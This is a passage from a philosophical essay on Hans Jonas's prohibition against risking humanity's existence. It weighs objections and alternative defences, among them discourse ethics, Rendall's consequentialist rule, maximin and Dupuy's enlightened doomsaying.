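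Jonas held that people owe this duty to what he called "the Idea of Man", and not to the particular people who will live later. In a passage that Chernilo quotes, he wrote that what matters is "to keep open the horizon of possibilities" that comes with the existence of the species. He didn't mean a blueprint for the perfect person. The idea also explains why the prohibition covers humanity's essence as well as its existence. A population that could no longer take responsibility for anything would fall short of the idea, even if it were perfectly content.

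The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher objected that Jonas's idea of the human being is unclear. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* answers that it means only a being capable of responsibility. Theis is harder to satisfy, because Jonas often wrote of the "true" human being without describing one, and somebody would have to decide what counts. Defining human beings only by their capacity for responsibility avoids much of this problem, but it also protects less. People could still be responsible in a world where nobody died and nobody was born, so Jonas's worry about abolishing death would need other support.

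The narrow reading also makes it less obvious that the duty concerns *human* beings. Jonas said only that humans are the only species known to be capable of responsibility. If another species were capable of it too, responsibility could survive without humanity, and Jonas would need a further reason to forbid human extinction.

### The newborn child and the step from fact to value

In the eighteenth century, David Hume pointed out that statements about what is don't by themselves imply anything about what people ought to do. Jonas seems to ignore this when he moves from the fact that organisms have purposes to a duty to preserve some of them. His favourite counterexample to Hume's point was a newborn child, whose mere breathing, he wrote, addresses an undeniable "ought" to the people around it, namely to take care of it. He told anyone who doubted this, "Look and you know."

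Jonas also used the newborn as his model for responsibility in general. Parents owe their child care without agreeing terms with it or expecting anything in return. They caused it to exist, it can't keep itself alive, and their task includes raising it to take responsibility in turn. This makes the child a good model for duties to later generations, who can't bargain with the living or repay them.

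Jonas also had a more theoretical reply to Hume. He argued that the gap between facts and values exists only if nature contains no values, and that this is a metaphysical assumption science hasn't proved. He was right that it is an assumption, but Hume's point was about logic and holds whatever nature contains. If nature does contain values, Jonas's argument starts from a value, and a critic can reject that starting point, so the disagreement returns to the axiom about purpose.

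This leaves the child as the main evidence. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people might look at a newborn and feel no responsibility, and that even one such person would mean Jonas's theory isn't universally valid. But a person's failure to feel a responsibility doesn't show that there is none, just as a colour-blind person doesn't refute the claim that tomatoes are red. Jonas himself distinguished whether a duty is valid from whether anyone feels it. Donnelley grants that Jonas can't guarantee he has read experience correctly, but thinks this is true of every philosophy that starts from experience.

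A bigger problem is that the example concerns a child who already exists. Almost everyone agrees that people should look after a baby, including those who think it would be fine if nobody had any more babies. Jonas himself held that a child has no right to exist before it exists. He tried to connect the two cases by saying that humanity begins anew with every birth, so responsibility for the child includes responsibility for the species. But the duty to feed a child doesn't imply a duty to ensure that there will always be children.

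### The suspicion of theology

Some readers suspect that the real foundation of humanity's duty to go on existing is religious. Theis points to a 1961 essay in which Jonas described human beings as mortal trustees of an immortal, divine cause. In a myth Jonas invented, excerpted in Manchester Jewish Studies' *Darwin's Jews*, a deity gives itself up to the chances of the world, and its "prodigal stake" begins to be redeemed when life appears. Human extinction would then ruin the deity's venture too. Theis also suspects that Jonas's "true" human being owes something to the biblical idea that God created people in his own image.

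Jonas gave such readers some encouragement. He wrote in the book that a duty towards people who don't yet exist might be impossible to justify without religion. In the 1972 address he had said that only awe of the sacred, "with its unqualified veto", does not depend on calculations about fear and uncertain consequences. But he added that religion could no longer be relied on for this, and that ethics would have to be based on reason.

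His defenders can fairly say that the origin of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true. The argument in the book never uses God as a premise, and *Responsibility in an Era of Modern Technology and Nihilism. Part 2* (Wolff, 2009) treats the myth as one of the motives for Jonas's work, alongside fear. But the prohibition requires an unqualified veto, and Jonas had trouble finding a secular basis for one. Dietrich Böhler, a Berlin philosopher who helped edit Jonas's collected works, reports in *Was gilt?* (2017) that Jonas admitted his theory of value was a "metaphysical belief" that could justify only an option, and that he could get no further although it was necessary to do so.

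### People who never exist

Jonas's argument from consent fails in the case of sudden extinction, because there would be no later people to wrong. He accepted that someone who doesn't exist has no claim to anything, including existence, so he described the duty to ensure humanity's continued existence as owed to the idea of man and avoided speaking of future people's rights.

Jonas's solution also helps with a puzzle made famous by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a government chooses a reckless energy policy that leaves the world much poorer in two hundred years. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive then would never have been born under a more careful policy. If their lives are worth living, they can hardly complain that the policy made them worse off. A theory based on the rights of particular individuals therefore cannot easily explain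 what the government did wrong. Jonas can say that the policy damaged the conditions for responsible human life, whoever lives it.

But many philosophers think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and they will find a duty to an idea mysterious. Jonas could answer that many people would think it wrong to destroy a cave painting that nobody else would ever have found, even though the act has no victim. The example shows that the notion of a victimless wrong isn't absurd, though hardly anyone would give the painting priority over every human interest, as Jonas did with the idea of man.

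Because of this priority, Jonas's duty would require humanity to continue for the sake of the idea even if people were permanently miserable. He could reply that people who can still take responsibility can also improve their situation, and that extinction would permanently end that chance. This is a strong reason for them to carry on while there is hope. If there were no hope, they might reasonably ask why the idea should matter more than they do.

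### Does the duty require more people?

If responsibility is so valuable, it might seem that people should create as many people capable of it as they can. Some of Jonas's own statements suggest this. He wrote that a possible good demands to become actual wherever there is a will that can hear the demand, which would seem to apply to a couple deciding whether to have a fifth child.

Jonas avoided this conclusion by treating humanity's existence as a commitment that began by accident. In a passage Chernilo quotes, he wrote that there "could be no commandment to invent such creatures in the first place", because there was nobody to receive it. Once human beings exist, they have to ensure that responsibility continues to exist in the world. Ten billion people don't fulfil this duty better than one billion, provided that the smaller population can last. No particular couple has to have children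 as long as enough other people do.

This makes the duty closer to keeping responsibility in existence than to creating as much of it as possible. That fits the prohibition on wagering humanity's existence, because a rule against losing something need not be a rule to maximise it. But it is hard to reconcile with the claim that every possible good demands to exist. Jonas would do better to drop that claim and rely on the narrower one that responsible beings must not let responsibility die out. He would then have to defend the narrower claim without deriving it from the value of purpose in general.

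### Apel and Böhler: the duty in every argument

Karl-Otto Apel, a German philosopher of Jonas's time, thought that the duty could be justified without a theory of nature. His approach, discourse ethics, begins with what people do when they argue. Suppose someone says, "Nobody has any duties to future generations." If she means it, she claims that it is true, offers to support it with reasons, and expects others to judge those reasons on their merits. If she then refused to hear objections from people she disliked, she would contradict what she had claimed to be doing. If she denied that arguments have such rules, she would have to argue for her denial and so accept the rules.

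Apel presented this idea in a lecture in Gothenburg in 1967, twelve years before Jonas's book. He concluded that anyone who argues has already accepted the moral principle of acting only in ways that could win the reasoned agreement of all possible participants under ideal conditions. This group has no limit in time, so it includes people who aren't yet born.

Böhler combined this principle with Jonas's concern about technology, holding that people should act so that the effects are compatible with the permanence of life capable of responsibility on earth. The wording is close to Jonas's own imperative, but Böhler's reason is different. In *Ethik der Verantwortung*, Burckhart (2012) explains that people who destroyed the possibility of discussion would lose what gives their own claims meaning. He quotes another discourse ethicist, Wolfgang Kuhlmann, who held that this approach can justify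 the duty to work for the survival of the species and preserve the natural conditions it depends on.

This argument has a considerable advantage over Jonas's, because a critic can reject his axiom about purpose without contradiction but can't argue against the rules of argument without using them. But those rules may not require that there always be someone to argue with. A mathematician who proves a theorem on the last day of the world has still proved it. She claims that anyone who checked the proof would accept it, and this can be true even if nobody is left to check.

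A discourse ethicist could answer that people make mistakes, so anyone who takes truth seriously must want others to be able to correct them. This is a good reason to keep humanity going, but a weaker one than the original argument was supposed to provide, because a person can value future correction and still think something else matters more.

Apel and Böhler also disagreed about how much discourse ethics could prove. In a public conversation with Jonas in Kiel, Apel said that it has only a formal norm, which is that people should settle all conflicts by argument. Böhler thought this far too little and believed that reflection on argument could establish concrete duties. If Apel was right, discourse ethics can't ban particular gambles in advance, and people would have to argue about each one.

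### Survival without justice

Apel's other complaint was that Jonas protects humanity's survival but neglects justice and emancipation. If the rich countries prevented an ecological collapse by letting the poorest billion people starve, humanity would continue, and the survivors would be as capable of responsibility as before. The duty that there be human beings therefore gives no reason to object. It also gives no reason to free people from poverty or oppression, so long as the species isn't in danger.

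Burckhart traces the problem to Jonas's models of responsibility, which are parents caring for children and statesmen caring for citizens. In both, one side has power over the other, and nobody has to justify a decision to an equal. Discourse ethics requires such justification, and it also requires people to speak up for the interests of those who can't take part, such as the unborn.

Jonas never meant his imperative to replace the rest of morality. In the 1972 address he said that the old rules of justice, charity and honesty still hold in everyday dealings between people. Wolff makes a similar point with one of Jonas's own examples, in which someone can save either a child or a valuable work of art from a burning house. Jonas chose the child, but Wolff observes that he didn't use the imperative of responsibility to decide this and couldn't have, because losing one child doesn't endanger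 humanity. The imperative therefore needs other moral principles beside it.

This answers the charge that Jonas would permit mass starvation, since ordinary justice forbids it. But it doesn't tell governments how to share the sacrifices that the imperative demands, and Jonas offered little help with this. The objection therefore shows only that the prohibition is incomplete.

### Wolff's reading without foundations

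Wolff subtitled the first of his two articles on Jonas "A Non-Foundational Rereading". He separates two things that Jonas called responsibility. One is "ethicity", by which he means the beginning of ethics, or what makes anything an ethical matter at all. The other is a "foundational rule" for action. Wolff translates the German word *Grundsatz* this way, instead of as "axiom" like the English edition, because Jonas meant to justify the rule and didn't think it self-evident.

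The distinction makes it possible to keep much of Jonas's argument without his theory of nature. People already feel responsible for others who are vulnerable, and they pick up a crying child without first needing proof that purpose is better than purposelessness. Someone who starts from this experience can treat the rule as an attempt to extend a familiar kind of responsibility to powers that now affect the whole species. The case for the rule then depends on how well it fits people's other beliefs about responsibility and how well it deals with modern technology.

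A reading of this kind requires readers to accept much less and would probably persuade more of them, but it also gives the rule less authority. If the prohibition rests on people's considered convictions, their other convictions can count against it, including the common belief that a tiny risk is sometimes worth taking.

### How much of the prohibition survives

Jonas's own foundation is the only one of these that could support an absolute rule. If responsible beings have an unconditional duty to keep responsibility in the world, then no benefit can cancel it. Any benefit won by gambling would be a good within human life, while the stake would be the existence of anyone who could have duties at all. On this view the two can't be weighed against each other, so even a larger prize wouldn't justify the gamble.

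Even so, "nobody may ever risk humanity" doesn't automatically follow from "humanity must exist". Jonas's own model of responsibility is the parent, who has about as strong a duty as anyone to keep a child alive. Parents still drive their children to the beach, despite the well-documented danger of a crash. Jonas could reply that no parent can avoid every risk, and that humanity survives the death of a child but not its own. That is a reason to be far more careful with the species, but it doesn't establish that the acceptable risk is zero.

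Without the metaphysics, a strong presumption against gambling with humanity remains. Discourse ethics supports a demanding version of it, because anyone who wanted to take the gamble would need reasons that everyone affected could accept, including people who may never be born. Wolff's approach supports a looser version, based on responsibilities that people already recognise. Either version would condemn taking a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity for the sake of greater comfort, but neither can guarantee the same answer if the chance is one in a trillion and the prize is an end to most disease. To decide how strong the presumption should be in that case, people would have to consider how much good an extinction would prevent, which is the kind of reason Jonas had set aside at the start.

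## The rule defended by its results

In a paper on Pascalian wagering, written for a Cambridge workshop on climate ethics, Rendall argues that *consequentialists*, who judge actions by how good their results are, should still rule out gambles with humanity's survival. He argues that they will get better results that way than by weighing each gamble separately. Rendall notes that people usually treat Jonas's imperative as a rival to cost-benefit analysis because Jonas refused to let anyone compare the gains from such gambles with the losses, but he thinks they are mistaken.

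### An enormous but finite loss

Rendall starts with a dispute between two climate economists. In 2009 Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 studies and warned of a small chance that the planet would warm by ten or even twenty degrees. He argued that even an unlikely disaster on that scale could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. William Nordhaus replied that such a disaster would require several improbable things at once, including governments that kept ignoring the danger signs. He also thought that anyone who treated such losses as infinite would "drown in a sea of anxiety", because there is no end to the infinite disasters we can imagine.

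Rendall avoids this problem by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss. One reason to do so, given by Birnbacher (2009) in *Responsibility for Future Generations*, is that the number of future generations is certainly finite, so their total welfare can't be infinite.

If losses are finite, people can compare dangers. Rendall borrows an example from the philosopher Neil Manson, in which cuts in greenhouse gas emissions cause a worldwide depression, militarist governments take power and a nuclear war follows. This could conceivably happen, so if extinction were infinitely bad, Hájek's objection to Pascal would apply and neither cutting emissions nor letting them rise would be better. If extinction is enormously but finitely bad, it matters which course is more likely to end in disaster, and Rendall thinks letting emissions rise is much more dangerous.

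Even a finite loss can justify great caution, as a rough calculation shows. If 100 million people were born every year for the next 100,000 years, ten trillion people would live. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean losing ten million lives on average, and very few projects are worth that. A one-in-a-trillion chance would mean losing ten, and an end to most disease would obviously be worth that. So someone who counts future lives will refuse many gambles that sound safe, but will accept some that Jonas would forbid.

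The calculation depends on the controversial assumption that it is a loss when people are never born. Birnbacher reports that the philosopher Günther Patzig thought people must provide for whoever will live anyway but have no duty to make sure that anyone will. Patzig would have found it regrettable if humanity became sterile, but not morally wrong as long as nobody was harmed. Someone who shared this view would still want to prevent a violent extinction, which would kill about eight billion people. But a one-in-a-million chance of that amounts to 8,000 deaths on average, far fewer than car crashes cause every year.

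Birnbacher contrasts Patzig's view with total utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest sum of welfare. For a total utilitarian, the disappearance of conscious life would be a moral disaster even if it hurt nobody, provided that the lives it prevented would have been worth living. Rendall's defence is strongest when combined with a view like this. The combined position differs from Jonas's in another way, since Jonas wanted humanity to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness.

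### Insuring against the less likely theory

Weitzman compared precaution to fire insurance. One adviser tells a homeowner not to buy a policy because few houses of that kind burn down, and another says full cover is essential. If the advisers seem equally credible, should the homeowner decide by tossing a coin?

Rendall gives figures for a similar case. The homeowner is 60 percent confident in the first adviser, who puts the chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and 40 percent confident in the second, who puts it at 1 in 1,000. (In the text of Rendall's draft, both advisers say 1 in 1,000, but his calculation uses 1 in 10,000 for the first.) Insurance costs $200 a year and is worth $500,000 if the house burns down.

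- Overall chance of a fire: 0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.00046
- Expected payout: 0.00046 × $500,000 = $230

The policy is worth buying because the expected payout is $30 more than the premium. A homeowner who followed only the more credible adviser would expect a payout of just $50 and turn the policy down. But the policy is worth buying as long as the pessimistic adviser has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

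Jonas gives the bad prognosis priority over the good one when both are equally well grounded. Rendall's argument goes further, because it can support acting on the bad prognosis even when the good one has more evidence behind it.

But at a premium of $250, the same homeowner should decline the policy. Insurance reasoning supports caution only up to a certain price, and Jonas set no limit on what people should give up to protect humanity. The comparison is also imperfect because an insurer can pay for a new house, but nobody could compensate an extinct species. Precautions against extinction are more like a sprinkler system, which is worth installing only if it makes a fatal fire less likely. People therefore need to know how much each precaution reduces the danger, as well as how terrible the danger is.

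### Why a rule and not a calculation

Rendall's reasoning so far supports weighing every gamble with great care. He then argues, citing the philosopher Micha Werner's *Risiko und Rationalität* (2003), that calculating costs and benefits each time would be neither practical nor necessary. He concludes that societies should rule such gambles out so that nobody takes them lightly, and he refers readers to a similar passage in Birnbacher's 1988 book on responsibility for future generations.

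Consequentialists have long recommended this sort of rule. Suppose a woman has had three beers and wonders whether she is fit to drive. She could estimate her chance of crashing, but the beer impairs her judgement, and her wish to get home may bias it. She will do better over the years if she never drives after drinking, even though she would have arrived safely on most of those nights.

People who want to gamble with humanity's survival are in a similar position. Those who know a project best are usually building it, and they benefit from a low estimate of the danger. Even an honest estimate of a tiny danger may be badly wrong. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the planet, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the real danger is one in 1,000. The possible mistake contributes a one-in-ten-million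 chance of disaster, a hundred times their estimate.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that experts have made mistakes before, and that for everyone else the possibility that they are wrong again may be "a dominant part of the risk". A rational person takes this into account, so public distrust of a very low official estimate isn't necessarily foolish.

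Rendall finds support for his reading in Jonas's own words. In the English edition, Jonas wrote that the size of the stakes, combined with people's limited ability to predict, leads to a "pragmatic rule" that gives the prophecy of doom priority. This sounds like a rule a consequentialist could adopt. However, Jonas used the phrase for the priority of the bad prognosis, not for the prohibition, which he based on a duty that doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict. If forecasting improved so much that everyone could see a particular gamble was worth taking, the pragmatic rule would lose its purpose, but Jonas would still forbid the gamble.

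A rule also saves less work than it seems to. Like Jonas, Wagner holds in *Prolegomena zu einer Ethik des Risikos* (2003) that declining to act can be dangerous too and needs justification. Rendall's rule removes the need to add up the benefits of a forbidden gamble, but someone must still judge which gambles are dangerous enough to forbid, and Rendall would forbid only a few.

### Small risks taken many times

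People also tend to judge each gamble as if it were the only one. If each gamble has an independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one ends in disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Number of gambles | Chance of disaster at 1% each | Chance of disaster at 0.1% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% |
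| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

Successive governments could each dismiss a 1 percent risk of extinction as negligible, but after a hundred such decisions humanity would probably be extinct. Rendall notes that the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a 10 percent chance of human extinction per century. At that rate, humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving seven centuries. He concludes that if people keep running even small risks, they are bound to lose eventually. He has made the same argument about nuclear weapons, holding that war is inevitable if countries try to rely on deterrence forever.

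Someone who keeps gambling is bound to lose only if the risk doesn't shrink quickly enough. If the first gamble carried a 1 percent risk of disaster and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2 percent however long people continued. So the arithmetic is a strong argument against making a habit of such gambles, but a weaker one against taking a few on the way to a safer world.

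Repetition does not by itself refute the rule of maximising expected value. Suppose a gamble has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and otherwise makes the whole human future 2 percent better. It multiplies the future's expected value by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098, so someone who maximises expected value will take it. After a hundred such gambles, the expected value is about 2.65 times what it was, but the chance that humanity has survived is only 37 percent. After five hundred, the expected value is about 130 times what it was, and humanity is almost certainly extinct.

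Many people would see this as a reason to distrust expected value when everything is at stake. A consequentialist who wants to keep using it can reply that hardly any technology improves the entire future, because people who refuse a dangerous invention, or their descendants, will often find a safer way to get the same benefit. If that takes fifty years, the gamble gains 2 percent for only fifty of a possible 100,000 years, and the largest risk worth taking for it falls from nearly 2 percent to about one in 100,000. Delay does harm, especially to people who die waiting, but extinction can't be reversed. I think this is the best reason for a consequentialist to be nearly as strict as Jonas.

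If the Stern Review's figure is right and humanity faces a 10 percent chance of extinction every century, it can expect to survive only about nine more centuries. At 100 million births a year, that makes 90 billion future people. The expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is then 90,000 lives, compared with ten million in a safer world with ten trillion future people. So people who are very pessimistic about other dangers have less reason to refuse one more. The argument from future lives has its full force only for those who think humanity could eventually become much safer.

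### Maximin and its conditions

All of these calculations need probabilities, which Jonas thought nobody could have for the remote effects of technology. Maximin doesn't need them, so several philosophers have used it to defend precaution.

The philosopher John Rawls made the maximin rule famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing what position they would have in it, and thought they should choose as if they might end up in the worst one. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He described someone in New York who can keep a dull, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for a much better one. The worst outcome of flying is death in a plane crash, so someone following maximin would keep the dull job, however safe the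 flight. Harsanyi thought that people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance should maximise expected utility instead.

The usual answer is that maximin is a good rule only in special circumstances. Rawls had named several, and the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used them in 2006 to build what he called a core precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives his conditions for applying maximin as follows:

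1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are in some adequate sense realistic.

Harsanyi's example of the traveller doesn't meet these conditions. Airlines keep good records of crashes, and the traveller cares a lot about the better job. Gardiner can therefore agree with Harsanyi about the flight and still recommend maximin where all four conditions hold. He thinks the conditions fit people's judgements about buying insurance and about climate change, where the real disagreement is over whether the conditions are met.

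Jonas's case for the prohibition closely matches the conditions listed, though he argued on other grounds. He thought long-range prediction was hopeless, described technology as improving an already bearable life, regarded the loss of humanity as intolerable, and in his more careful passages excluded mere fantasies. But this defence would stop working if any of the conditions did not hold.

If reliable probabilities became available, maximin would lose its advantage. Better science could then make a gamble permissible by showing that the danger, though real, was small. Jonas would have found this strange, since he thought that knowing the odds doesn't give anyone the right to bet with humanity.

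Whether people have little to gain depends on who they are. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who needs their last euro for the next meal and would benefit little from a second. It is rational for them to refuse an even bet. Someone else might lose a euro without harm but, by winning one, be able to buy something they had always wanted, so it is rational for them to accept. Jonas's rejection of meliorism had the same weakness, since comfortable people have less to gain from a new technology than people it might cure.

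Birnbacher also considers fairness between generations. If later people will be richer, it seems unfair to ask people now to make sacrifices so that their descendants can be richer still. But if later people may be worse off, sacrifices now protect them from disaster and are much easier to accept. Birnbacher calls these the optimistic and pessimistic views of the future, and places Jonas's heuristics of fear on the pessimistic side. Caution is therefore easier to justify when there is some reason to expect decline.

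Gottschalk-Mazouz gives a reason for caution that applies on either view. Nobody knows what people in the distant future will enjoy, because tastes change, but it is fairly clear what will make them suffer. Someone acting on their behalf can therefore be more confident about which harms to prevent than which benefits to pursue.

The remaining difficulty is that the cautious option must guarantee an acceptable outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hansson's case of a dying lake, where scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would help. The treatment might save the lake, or it might be useless because the lake will recover anyway or because nothing can save it. In every case it will harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17, because it may die anyway,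 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Someone who followed maximin would therefore leave the lake alone.

Another rule, *minimax regret*, gives the opposite answer. A person who follows it works out how much worse each choice could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the choice for which that gap is smallest. Treating a lake that didn't need it, or that couldn't be saved, would leave them 5 worse off than not treating it. Failing to treat a lake that the chemical would have saved would leave them 7 worse off, so they add the chemical. If humanity were already in serious danger, someone who followed maximin might refuse a rescue that required large sacrifices, for the same bad reason. Gardiner's conditions avoid this result, because letting humanity die isn't an acceptable minimum. But they also limit his principle to cases where at least one option is reasonably safe.

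### Extra weight for the worst case

Some defenders of precaution think certain losses are so bad that no gain could make up for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this reading of "little to gain" to Jonathan Aldred. This reading brings maximin much closer to Jonas, because even a cure for every disease would then count for little beside the risk of extinction. But it also assumes that the loss can't be weighed against anything, which is what a consequentialist was supposed to prove.

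Lara Buchak takes a more moderate approach in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*. She distinguishes two reasons for concentrating on the worst case. People may be unable to assign precise probabilities, and so decide as if the odds were unfavourable, or they may give bad outcomes more weight than an expected-value calculation would. The second reason can support caution even when the probabilities are known, so it would still apply if better science supplied the probabilities that Gardiner's defence assumes are missing. But as long as the extra weight is finite, a sufficiently small risk can still be worth taking.

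Considering only the worst case is also dangerous, because extinction may not be the worst outcome. A very long future in which most people are miserable would arguably be worse. Someone who applied maximin across all possible futures could then prefer extinction, since it would rule out the long misery. Defenders of the prohibition have to deny that such a future is a realistic possibility or stop using maximin to defend it.

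Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi were working from different moral ideals, so their dispute may not be about the best way to get good results. Harsanyi's model adds up everyone's utility impersonally, while Rawls's represents free people who deal with each other on fair terms. If Moehler is right, anyone who uses maximin to protect humanity is partly relying on a view about what people may impose on one another, so the defence is no longer purely about results.

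In *Ethik des Risikos* (2008), a survey published by the Swiss ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, Rath concludes that Harsanyi's approach, maximin and the precautionary principle are all incomplete, because each deals with a limited range of cases. Thalos goes further in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), arguing against Gardiner that a handful of different practices from navigation fit people's intuitions about precaution better than his single principle does. This would be a problem for a general theory of precaution, but less of one for the prohibition, which covers only one kind of disaster.

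### What remains of "never"

A defence based on results may protect humanity's existence but not its essence, and Jonas wanted to protect both. Birnbacher distinguishes theories that count only the satisfaction of people's wants from theories that also set ideals for what people should be like, and he puts Jonas in the second group. Birnbacher gives priority to wants, because nearly everyone accepts that satisfaction is good for the person who has it, while people keep disagreeing about dignity and virtue. A consequentialist who agrees with him will find it hard to object to the society in *Brave New World*, where most people have what they want. To forbid gambling with humanity's essence, a consequentialist would have to count freedom and responsibility as good results in themselves and justify doing so.

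Even where only survival is at stake, a rule that people follow for its results should allow exceptions when breaking it would have better results. The one-in-a-trillion gamble that ends most disease is an obvious candidate. Rendall can answer that people shouldn't look for exceptions, because they are so likely to misjudge them. A woman who never drives after drinking knows that she would have been fine on some nights, but she keeps to the rule because she can't reliably tell which ones.

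The answer works for anyone about to make a decision under pressure. A legislature could forbid officials to approve any project in a certain class and give them no power to grant exemptions. For the officials, the rule would be absolute. But somebody has to define the class, and they can take their time, consult critics of the project and leave out vanishingly small dangers. On Rendall's view, they would be right to do this and to change the definition later if they learned more.

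Some consequentialists hold a stricter view, *rule-consequentialism*, on which an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. They can say that a forbidden gamble is wrong even in the rare case where it would turn out well. The philosopher Brad Hooker's version includes a rule requiring people to prevent disasters. He argues that the effort of teaching such a rule to everyone limits how much it can demand. Kaczmarek replies in *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) that there is no such limit when the disaster is the end of humanity. Kaczmarek doesn't think this makes the theory unbearable, because removing lasting global harms would also improve humanity's long-run chances. People can therefore expect their situation to get better.

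But a rule to prevent disasters can conflict with a rule against gambling. If a small risk to humanity's survival were the only way to stop a tyrant from conquering the world, Hooker's followers would have to decide which rule comes first. They might well put survival first, as Jonas did, but their reason would be that a society with that priority can expect to do better. Evidence that it would do worse would give them a reason to change the order, while Jonas wouldn't have accepted any such evidence.

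So consequentialists can defend an absolute rule for people making particular decisions, but they can't defend the claim that no gamble with humanity could ever be right. That defence might be enough in practice if everyone kept to the rule. But people who know the reason for the rule also know that exceptions are possible, and those who want to take a gamble will say that theirs is an exception. They are most likely to say so when the possible gain is large and the disaster still seems remote, which is when the rule is most needed.

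## Dupuy's proposal to treat the catastrophe as certain

A rule against gambling with humanity is of little use if people can't bring themselves to believe in the danger, and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thinks they usually can't. Jonas had said that people must treat a possible catastrophe as if it were certain when they decide what to do. Dupuy turned this advice into a theory of time, which he calls *enlightened doomsaying*. He argues that people should picture a future catastrophe as already fixed, so that they find the will to prevent it. He set out the theory in a 2002 book, translated into English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022).

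### Knowing without believing

The precautionary principle, which entered French environmental law in 1995, tells governments not to let scientific uncertainty delay action. Dupuy (2003), in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé*, objects that uncertainty was never the main obstacle, because people often know that a disaster is coming and still don't believe it. He points out that before anyone talked about precaution, governments didn't prevent even the dangers they were sure of, and acted only after the disaster had happened.

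Dupuy cites the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war with Germany had seemed to him both probable and impossible. When Germany declared war, Bergson was struck by how easily it became real. Dupuy thinks catastrophes generally look impossible until they happen and normal soon afterwards. He writes that less than a month after 11 September 2001, American officials had to remind the public how grave the attacks had been.

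Dupuy's main example is climate change. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he notes that scientists expected between two and six degrees of warming by 2100, and that half of this range came from uncertainty about how far people would cut emissions. He says it would be absurd to explain people's inaction by their uncertainty about whether they will act.

More evidence may even reassure people at the wrong moment. In *Penser les évènements extrêmes*, Dupuy (2010) borrows a story from the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot about a sailor in fog who does not know whether he is on a pond, a lake or an ocean. In the story, bodies of water larger than any given size are, on average, twice that size. After ten days without seeing the far shore, the sailor should expect ten more days at sea, and after a hundred days, a hundred more. He therefore expects the longest remaining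 voyage just before the shore appears. Dupuy sees the same pattern in financial bubbles and advises people to be most wary when they have the best reasons for optimism.

This diagnosis explains some failures to act, but not all of them. A fishing crew may keep fishing even though it is convinced that the cod will run out, because other boats would take whatever it left. A stronger belief would help the crew less than an agreement that binds the other boats. And governments did act on scientists' warnings about the ozone layer.

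Disbelief can also be reasonable. In the 2003 text, Dupuy wrote that new discoveries were no longer delaying the end of cheap fossil fuels and that extraction techniques had reached their limits. He added that none of this was uncertain. Within ten years, drilling in shale had opened large new supplies of oil and gas.

### A future without branches

People normally think of the future as a tree, with a branch for each thing that might happen. Most warnings about disasters describe a branch that people can still avoid. For example, France's road traffic service, Bison Futé, warns drivers about jams on holiday weekends. If enough drivers then stay at home and the roads are clear, nobody concludes that the service was wrong, because it only described what would have happened if they hadn't changed their plans.

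Dupuy's complaint is that a person who sees a branch leading to disaster also sees one leading around it. In the introduction to *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023), his book on nuclear war, he writes, "If catastrophe is merely possible, then its non-occurrence is equally possible". Strictly speaking this is false if "equally" refers to probability, but it is a fair description of how people comfort themselves. His remedy has four steps:

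1. Stop picturing many possible futures and suppose that there is only one, as fixed as the past.
2. Place the catastrophe in it.
3. Imagine living after the catastrophe and looking back. From there it seems to have been inevitable, however improbable it looks today.
4. Let this picture provoke the actions that keep the catastrophe from happening.

Dupuy illustrates the steps with a parable by Günther Anders. Noah, tired of being ignored, walks into town dressed in mourning. When people ask who has died, he replies that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he says, "Tomorrow". That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, "so that it may become false".

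Dupuy calls this way of seeing the future *projected time*, and compares it to a forecast that changes what it predicts. Suppose that when a government forecasts growth of *x* percent, firms respond by investing enough to produce growth of 3 + 0.4*x* percent. A forecast of 10 percent then leads to 7 percent growth and turns out wrong, while a forecast of 5 percent leads to 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 percent growth and comes true. Five percent is the *fixed point*, the only forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it. Dupuy's own example is French economic planning, which aimed to describe a future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to bring it about.

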